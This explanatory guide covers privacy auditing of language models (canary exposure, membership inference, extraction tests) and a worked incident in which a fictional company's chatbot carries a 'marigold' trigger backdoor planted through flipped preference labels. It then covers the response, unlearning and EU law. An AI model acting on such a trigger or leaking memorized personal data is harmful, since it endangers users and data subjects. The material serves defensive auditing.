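Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called *exposure*. The auditor puts every possible code into the same sentence, has the model calculate the probability of each version, and sorts the codes from most to least probable. The planted code's place in this list is its rank, and

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $N$ is the number of possible codes. There are a million six-digit codes. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits, and if it ranks in the middle, 1 bit.

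Codes the model has never seen have a median exposure of 1 bit. About one in 1,000 of them reaches 10 bits by chance, so one canary at that level among 1,000 is little evidence of memorization, but fifty would be strong evidence. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible codes and is 13.3 bits for a four-digit code, so exposures aren't directly comparable across formats.

For canaries in rejected answers, Brindle should sort the list in reverse. A code that DPO has pushed down to 100th from the bottom has an exposure of almost zero in the usual order, but 13.3 bits when counted from the bottom.

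Ranking every code can take too long, so the auditor can instead compare the planted code with a random sample of codes. A sample of 10,000 can't show an exposure much above 13 bits. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the sampled probabilities to estimate how many codes would rank above the planted one.

They used the method on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The model showed no sign of memorizing canaries that appeared once among a billion training sequences. Even when a canary appeared 10,000 times, its exposure reached only about 10 bits, too little for their extraction method to recover it.

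### How canary design changes the result

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that exposure depends heavily on whether the training prompt contains the secret. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Each canary's answer included an invented customer's name and a four-digit code. In some training runs the prompt also showed the code, and in others it had a blank in its place. The test prompts always had the blank.

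The median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits after 16 appearances when the training prompts had a blank in place of the code. When the prompts showed the code, the median stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, and when the researchers put in a different code, it copied that one every time.

An audit whose canaries all have the code in the prompt could therefore miss serious leakage from answers that add information not in the prompt, such as an expert's answer drawn from internal records. The result also makes incomplete redaction look risky. If Brindle's tool removes the plumber's number from the prompt but misses it in the chosen answer, the model can no longer learn to copy the number during SFT and may memorize it instead.

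Exposure also depends on when in training a canary appears. The next table gives the median exposure of canaries that appeared eight times, all within one fifth of training. The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the model's parameters.

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling during training | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

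The model partly forgets early canaries when the learning rate is constant, and late canaries barely change the model when the rate falls during training. Brindle's real records are spread over the whole run, so it should spread its canaries the same way.

A canary's exposure also depends on how often other canaries appear. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but 13.3 bits when others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues used only SFT, so the figures for DPO may differ.

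### Reading a membership test

Mitchell and colleagues score a canary by how much fine-tuning has raised the logarithm of its probability. For preference pairs, Brindle can use PREMIA.

The most useful result is the *true positive rate* (the share of training records that the test flags) at a very low *false positive rate* (the share of other records that it flags). Suppose Brindle tries two tests on 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 others:

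| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Training pairs flagged, with one false alarm | 100 | About 9 |

Test A identifies 100 pairs almost with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Test B gives a little information about every pair, and its scores follow two overlapping bell curves. Test B has the better AUROC, but Test A is more harmful because it lets an attacker be nearly sure about 100 pairs.

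A test can look successful when the model reveals nothing, if the training pairs differ from the comparison pairs in some other way. If Brindle's training pairs date from winter and the comparison pairs from summer, a program that flags every mention of heating will separate them without using the model. Auditors can check for this with a *blind* classifier, which sees only the records' text. If it beats guessing, the comparison is unfair. Auditors should also report results for each source separately, since the pooled AUROC was misleading in the P3M experiments.

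### The dispute over membership tests

Unfair comparisons misled much of the early research on language models. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its training records from before 2017 and its other records from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that blind methods, which don't use the model at all, can do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

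Tests on pretraining data also look weak when the comparison is fairer. According to Feng and colleagues, Duan and others found in 2024 that most tests barely beat guessing. They attributed this mainly to the huge amount of text and to models training on it only about once. Preference datasets are far smaller, and developers may train on them several times, so this finding doesn't show that preference datasets are safe.

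*Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), raises another objection. An outsider who accuses a company of using a text would need to know how often the test flags such a text when the company has not used it. Brindle's audit avoids this problem because the canaries to plant were chosen at random and the controls directly show the false-alarm rate.

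By 2025 critics of membership inference attacks were also proposing repairs. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues whose title includes the claim that these attacks "are rushing nowhere (and how to fix it)". CheckMIABench's solution is to compare text a model trained on just before a saved checkpoint with text it would train on just afterwards, since both come from the same distribution.

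*OLMo-Detect* instead matches the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. It covers nine kinds of training data for the OLMo 2 models, and on each a blind classifier did no better than guessing. The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUROC of only 0.68. For the more effective tests, material from purpose-built maths datasets was much easier to recognise than other text, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.59.

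When the researchers stopped matching the groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one test's AUROC rose by 0.29 while another's fell by 0.31. Comparing unmatched groups can therefore hide a leak or suggest one that doesn't exist.

On OLMo 2's DPO data, the 18 tests averaged 0.50, the same as guessing. This doesn't contradict PREMIA's high scores on Stack Exchange, because none of the tests compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, and OLMo 2 went through another training stage after DPO.

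### A lower bound on epsilon

A membership test can also check a claim of differential privacy. Applied to the outcome that a test flags a record, the definition requires $T\le e^{\varepsilon}F+\delta$, where $T$ is the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. This gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{T-\delta}{F}$$

If the test flags 10% of planted canaries and 0.1% of controls, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, before allowing for sampling error and $\delta$. A $\delta$ of one in 100,000 makes almost no difference. If Brindle had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, this result would point to a mistake in its software or its calculations.

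Sampling error matters much more. Suppose the test flags 100 of 1,000 planted canaries and one of 1,000 controls. The 95% confidence range for the canary rate $T$ starts at 8.2%, and the range for the control rate $F$ extends to 0.56%, so the cautious bound is $\ln(8.2/0.56)$, or about 2.7. If the test flagged ten of 10,000 controls instead, the bound would be 3.8. Even a perfect test on 1,000 canaries and 1,000 controls can't establish a bound above about 5.6.

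Repeating canaries makes them easier to detect but weakens the conclusion about any single record. A canary that appears ten times counts as a group of ten records. If the bound for the group is 4.6, the bound for a single record is only 0.46, ignoring $\delta$.

The definition also compares many training runs with and without one record, whereas Brindle has one run with 1,000 canaries that may affect each other. A formal audit therefore needs a procedure designed for a single run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used two such procedures on image models. Canaries optimized for detection raised the measured bounds to several times those from earlier work, though less consistently at $\varepsilon=1$. A low bound may therefore only mean that the canaries were poorly chosen.

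The training method can also keep an audit from detecting leakage. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), an auditing method mostly gave bounds above 1 when the researchers updated all of a language model's weights, but not always when they used LoRA.

A test can find some leakage even when a model's privacy guarantee holds. At $\varepsilon=3$, a test may still correctly flag up to 2% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested DPO models with 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 held-out pairs. Differentially private fine-tuning did not reduce membership inference enough, but training on privately generated synthetic pairs brought it close to chance.

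### Trying to extract records

Exposure and membership tests need the model's probabilities, while an extraction test examines the text the model writes. The simplest version gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether the model completes it correctly. Carlini and colleagues put a sentence with a social security number into a small collection of financial news. The trained model completed the number when given the words before it and its first two to four digits.

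A model can guess some text it never saw in training, so an extraction test needs a control. Pappu and colleagues used a control model. Mitchell and colleagues used control canaries, which were kept out of the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each canary and counted it as completed if the next ten tokens matched the original, allowing for up to five small edits. They then subtracted the number of completed controls from the number of completed planted canaries. If Brindle's chatbot completed 30 of 1,000 planted canaries and two of 1,000 controls, the difference would be 28.

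Mitchell and colleagues also found that the best canary depends on the test. They generated canaries with a language model set to choose less predictable words. Very unpredictable text worked best for membership inference, while moderately unpredictable text worked best for extraction. An audit that uses one kind of canary for both tests may underestimate one of the risks.

Brindle should also use ordinary prompts, such as a request for a plumber's phone number, and sample many answers to each. A test that always takes the most probable next word would miss a code that appears in one answer in ten. Even if no planted code appears in 100,000 sampled answers, the rate for such prompts could be as high as 30 answers in a million.

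Anyone with the chatbot's weights and training data can also repeat the search by Barbero and colleagues for outputs that closely match training records. Their method prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, so it doesn't directly apply to a chat service, where users can't control that marker. For Brindle, a close match in meaning is weak evidence of a leak by itself, since two customers may ask nearly the same question about a dripping tap. Brindle should check how often outputs match the held-out pairs just as closely, and search separately for exact phone numbers and addresses.

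If Brindle wants to publish answers written by its chatbot, it should audit that text too. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 emails generated by the first and tested the second for the original canaries. They detected canaries and reconstructed parts of some, although the signal was weaker than in the first model. Withholding the weights gives some protection, but the generated text can still leak training data.

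### What a negative result establishes

If every test comes back negative, Brindle knows only that these prompts and scores did not reveal these canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that other queries might still recover the codes, especially those written by a determined attacker. Real records may also be easier to extract than the canaries. An address that a customer pasted into 30 conversations is more exposed than a code that appears once.

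Measuring the probability a model gives to a fixed answer can miss leakage if the model learned from answers it wrote itself. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied a training method in which a student model writes its own answers and receives feedback based on reference answers that it never sees. The student's new answers revealed which records had been used in training, even where the probability of the reference answer could miss them. PPO also trains a model on its own answers, so Brindle should test new answers as well as the dataset's original ones.

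Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private. Brindle can make a negative result more convincing by showing that its tests can detect leakage. It could train a second copy of the chatbot on data where some canaries appear 64 times in the chosen answers and never in the prompts. If the tests miss even those, they provide little evidence about whether records that appear once have leaked. The copy should be separate because heavily repeated canaries could raise the exposure of the other canaries.

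## Acting on a finding and meeting legal duties

Suppose Brindle's trusted reward model disagrees with 130 of the 400 labels from one annotator at the labelling company. It would normally disagree with about 100, and chance typically moves that figure by about nine. Sixty of the prompts contain "marigold", and the reward model disagrees with the labels on 45 of them instead of the expected 15. The annotator's other 340 labels look normal.

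This strongly suggests that something is wrong with the 60 labels, but not why. The annotator may have misread an instruction, or somebody else may have used the account. Brindle asks two people to relabel the 60 pairs, mixed with 60 from other annotators, without showing them the old labels or telling them which pairs are suspect. They reject 47 of the suspect labels and 14 of the others. Brindle now has an incident to deal with, whatever the annotator intended.

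### Keeping the evidence and tracing the records

Deleting the 400 pairs straight away would make it harder to find out what happened. Brindle should first make read-only copies of the delivered file, the reward model's scores and every saved model trained on the data. On the same day, it should also ask the labelling company to keep its login and editing records, since many companies delete these on a schedule.

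The copies may contain personal information, so Brindle should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them. It can refer to the annotator by number and leave the name with the labelling company.

A hash can narrow down when the labels changed. If the labelling company hashed the batch when the annotator finished it and the hash still matches, the false labels were already in the batch and came through the annotator's account. If it doesn't match, somebody changed the file later. The annotator may then be innocent, and all 20,000 bought pairs are suspect because the same people handled them.

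In this case the hash matches, but the login records show that the 60 labels came from a device the annotator had never used. The labelling company checks whether that device opened any other accounts. Brindle searches for "marigold" in the rest of its preference pairs, its SFT examples and its PPO prompts, because an attacker who reaches two training stages may need fewer records at each. Neither search finds anything more.

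### Listing the affected models

Brindle then lists everything that learned from the 400 pairs, directly or through another model.

| Model or dataset | Connection to the 400 pairs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Trained on them | Withdraw |
| Current chatbot | Trained with that reward model | Restrict and test |
| Small version for phones | Trained on the current chatbot's answers | Restrict and test |
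| 5,000 newer preference pairs | The reward model chose the labels | Set aside and relabel |
| Hardware shop's customised copy | Started from the current chatbot | Tell the shop |
| Last year's chatbot | None, since it predates the delivery | Keep as a fallback |

The indirect connections are easy to miss. Brindle can complete this table only if it recorded which dataset versions and other models it used in each training run.

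Tests on the first two models confirm the problem. The reward model picks the right answer in 74 of 100 test pairs without "marigold" and in 41 with it. The backdoor has carried over to the chatbot, but only weakly, with essential safety advice missing from 3 of 300 answers without the word and 27 of 300 with it.

### Restricting the agent

The safest temporary measure is to switch customers back to last year's chatbot. If that isn't possible, Brindle should limit what the current chatbot can do. For example, if it can order spare parts and email tradespeople for customers, Brindle could require a person to approve every order and email, block connections to unfamiliar servers, and remove its access to customer accounts it doesn't need.

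These limits work even if Brindle has misidentified the trigger. Blocking prompts that contain "marigold" is less reliable, because a backdoor can respond to words that no poisoned record contains, as Fu and colleagues found using years as triggers. Having a person approve orders won't catch an answer about a socket that omits the advice to switch off the power, so Brindle should stop the chatbot answering questions about electrical work until the repair is finished.

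### Choosing a repair

Brindle can retrain from a clean checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the suspect data. It can instead train the current model further on clean data, or try *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

Retraining is the standard that unlearning tries to match. It is often practical for preference data because preference training comes late. Brindle can keep its base model and SFT model, which were not trained on the 400 pairs, and repeat only the reward model and PPO stages. A company that found poison in its pretraining data might have to repeat far more work. Retraining fails if the SFT model is not clean, so Brindle should test that model with "marigold" first.

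Brindle also has to decide whether to remove all 400 pairs or only the 60 with the trigger. Suppose it removed just 40 of the 60 because it was unsure about the rest. In the earlier example without regularization, the remaining 20 pairs would keep the triggered gap unchanged at −2.94. With the penalty used in that example, the gap would rise from −0.65 to 0.13, still well short of the clean value of 1.10. Removing all 400 pairs would discard 0.4% of the training data and also remove any second trigger they contain that Brindle hasn't found.

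Further training on clean data takes fewer resources, but it may only suppress the backdoor, not remove it. Brindle doesn't need to take that risk when it has a clean checkpoint.

### How well unlearning works

A simple form of unlearning, *gradient ascent*, runs training backwards on the unwanted records, so that the model fits them worse. The "marigold" example shows one difficulty. For a flipped pair, let $d$ again be the harmless answer's score minus the harmful answer's. The loss and its slope are

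$$\ell(d)=-\log\sigma(-d),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d}=\sigma(d)$$

Gradient ascent raises $d$ in proportion to this slope. The slope is only 0.05 at the backdoor's gap of −2.94 but 0.75 at the clean gap of 1.10, so the push is much weaker while the backdoor is intact than after it has gone. Nothing in the formula stops $d$ at 1.10, so the developer has to decide when to stop or add a second term that preserves the model's other behaviour.

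In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. The researchers concluded that unlearning offered limited benefit over retraining.

Similarly, unlearning, which is meant to remove private or copyrighted text from a model, may only make the text harder to extract. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after *quantization*, which rounds a model's parameters to fewer possible values so that it needs less memory. Unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. These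 methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54 and the nearest available value is 0.5, both versions become 0.5. This matters to Brindle because its phone version is likely to use quantization.

Later training can also bring the text back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that training an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter could make it produce memorized passages from the books again. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless data might therefore restore what the developer thought it had removed.

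None of these experiments used poisoned preference pairs, so unlearning might work better or worse on Brindle's chatbot. A developer who can't retrain should test the repaired model as is, after quantization, and after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. If the model leaks a phone number, the developer can also add a filter that blocks the number in answers. The filter works immediately, but it doesn't protect anyone if the weights leave the company.

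Brindle decides to discard all 400 pairs, relabel the 5,000 newer ones and retrain from the SFT model. It then builds a new phone version from the retrained chatbot. The labelling company secures the account and does not treat the annotator as the culprit.

### Data-protection law

If Brindle serves customers in the EU, it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. The wrong labels on invented repair questions may have little to do with privacy, but the intruder who stole the annotator's account may have seen the annotator's name and payment details. Under the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the authority about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The labelling company therefore can't wait until Brindle finishes retraining to report it.

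In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*). It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chances of extracting their data from the model and of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

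Brindle's canary tests can support a claim of anonymity but can't prove it, because they only test made-up records and the anonymity standard protects each real person. The EDPB advises authorities to also consider direct access to the model, and to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. Authorities may also look at whether the developer filtered the data and used regularization or differential privacy.

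If a developer used personal data unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, it can consider whether the developer could retrain. A clean checkpoint and good records may therefore help Brindle argue for a less drastic remedy.

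The hardware shop also has duties if it processes personal data in the model. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to carry out an appropriate check that the developer didn't process personal data unlawfully. For example, the shop could ask whether any of the data came from a breach and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

The opinion gives authorities an interpretation of the GDPR, which contains the binding rules. The EDPB's more recent *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend reliable sources, timestamps and checks on the data before training, but the July 2026 version is for public consultation. The guidelines concern companies that scrape websites or hire somebody to do it, so they apply at most indirectly to Brindle's user ratings.

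Ireland's Data Protection Commission considers that training models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools breaches the GDPR. Its *DPC statement on AI agents*, dated 4 December 2026, says several companies had planned such training and agreed not to do it after the regulator objected. The statement concerns tools connected to people's email and messaging accounts, so it doesn't settle what Brindle may do with an email that a customer pastes in. But the plumber, like the people the regulator wanted to protect, probably has no idea that the message reached an AI company, so Brindle would be wise to leave pairs containing such emails out of training.

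The law may also change. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) introduces a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff on training AI on personal data, including what proposed EU amendments would change.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules on data quality and poisoning, but the main ones cover only *high-risk* systems and don't apply yet. High-risk systems include certain tools for screening job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. A chatbot that gives home-repair advice would probably not qualify.

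The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of high-risk systems to manage where their data comes from and how people label it. Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", which leaves room for ordinary disagreement between annotators. The article doesn't mention deliberate tampering, which comes under cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists measures to be taken "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the poisoning of data and pretrained components. Neither article sets a maximum poisoning rate or names a test that developers must run.

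*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. Some products will be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

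Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply, but for now none can get that presumption for a poisoning test.

After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must report it to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days, with 10 days after a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first. To preserve evidence, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before telling the authorities. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not this article, so the article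 should have little practical effect before December 2027. Developers who want to prepare can use the draft guidance and reporting template in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation.

Since August 2025, different duties have applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*. These providers must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. These duties might apply to the supplier of Brindle's base model, but probably not to Brindle. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's guidelines for such providers as not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

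### Voluntary guidance

Two American publications are useful to an auditor but impose no duties by themselves. The first is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US standards agency NIST. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, knowledge and control over the system. It gives Brindle and the labelling company a shared vocabulary. In its terms, the intruder used control of training data to carry out a backdoor poisoning attack.

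*AI Data Security*, which US agencies published in May 2025 with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, is more practical. It advises organisations to track where their data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, control who can access it and delete it securely. Brindle could require its supplier to follow this advice by writing it into the contract, along with a right to see login records after an incident.

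| Text | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | Applies to its EU customers' data |
| EDPB opinion on AI models | Official interpretation | Shows how authorities are likely to judge the chatbot |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Probably none, unless it builds a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on the most capable models | May apply to its base-model supplier |
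| NIST AI 100-2 and *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Useful for audits and contracts |

### What an audit report must state

A reader who wasn't involved should be able to repeat the audit or see why its conclusion is too strong. "We tested the chatbot and found no backdoor" allows neither. Brindle's report on the retrained chatbot could include these entries:

| Item | Brindle's entry |
|---|---|
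| Data and model versions | Hashes of the old and new preference files, the SFT checkpoint and the final model; 400 pairs removed |
| Access | Auditors had the weights, training data and labelling company's login records, but not the base model's training data |
| Triggers tried | "Marigold" and 200 other suspicious words, with the full list attached |
| Result for "marigold" | Unsafe answers to 2 of 300 questions with the word and 3 of 300 without it |
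| Canaries | 1,000 planted and 1,000 controls; the model completed two of each |
| Error rates | The label check catches about 75% of flipped labels and wrongly flags 25% of honest ones |
| Not tested | Triggers that depend on a topic or several messages, languages other than English, and backdoors in the base model |

The report should also give the margin of error. With two unsafe answers among 300, the true rate on similar questions containing "marigold" could be as high as about 2%. For the other 200 words, Brindle should state how many questions it tested with each and the smallest effect it could have reliably detected.

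The canary result applies only to the retrained model, because Brindle planted new canaries for that run. The phone version also needs its own entries, because Brindle trained it separately and may have quantized it.

The report should state who ran the tests, who paid for them and which tests they chose before seeing any results. It should include failed and inconclusive tests. If Brindle can't publish the trigger list or the canaries without helping an attacker, it can give them to an independent reviewer and publish a hash of the list, so that nobody can change the list later without being detected.
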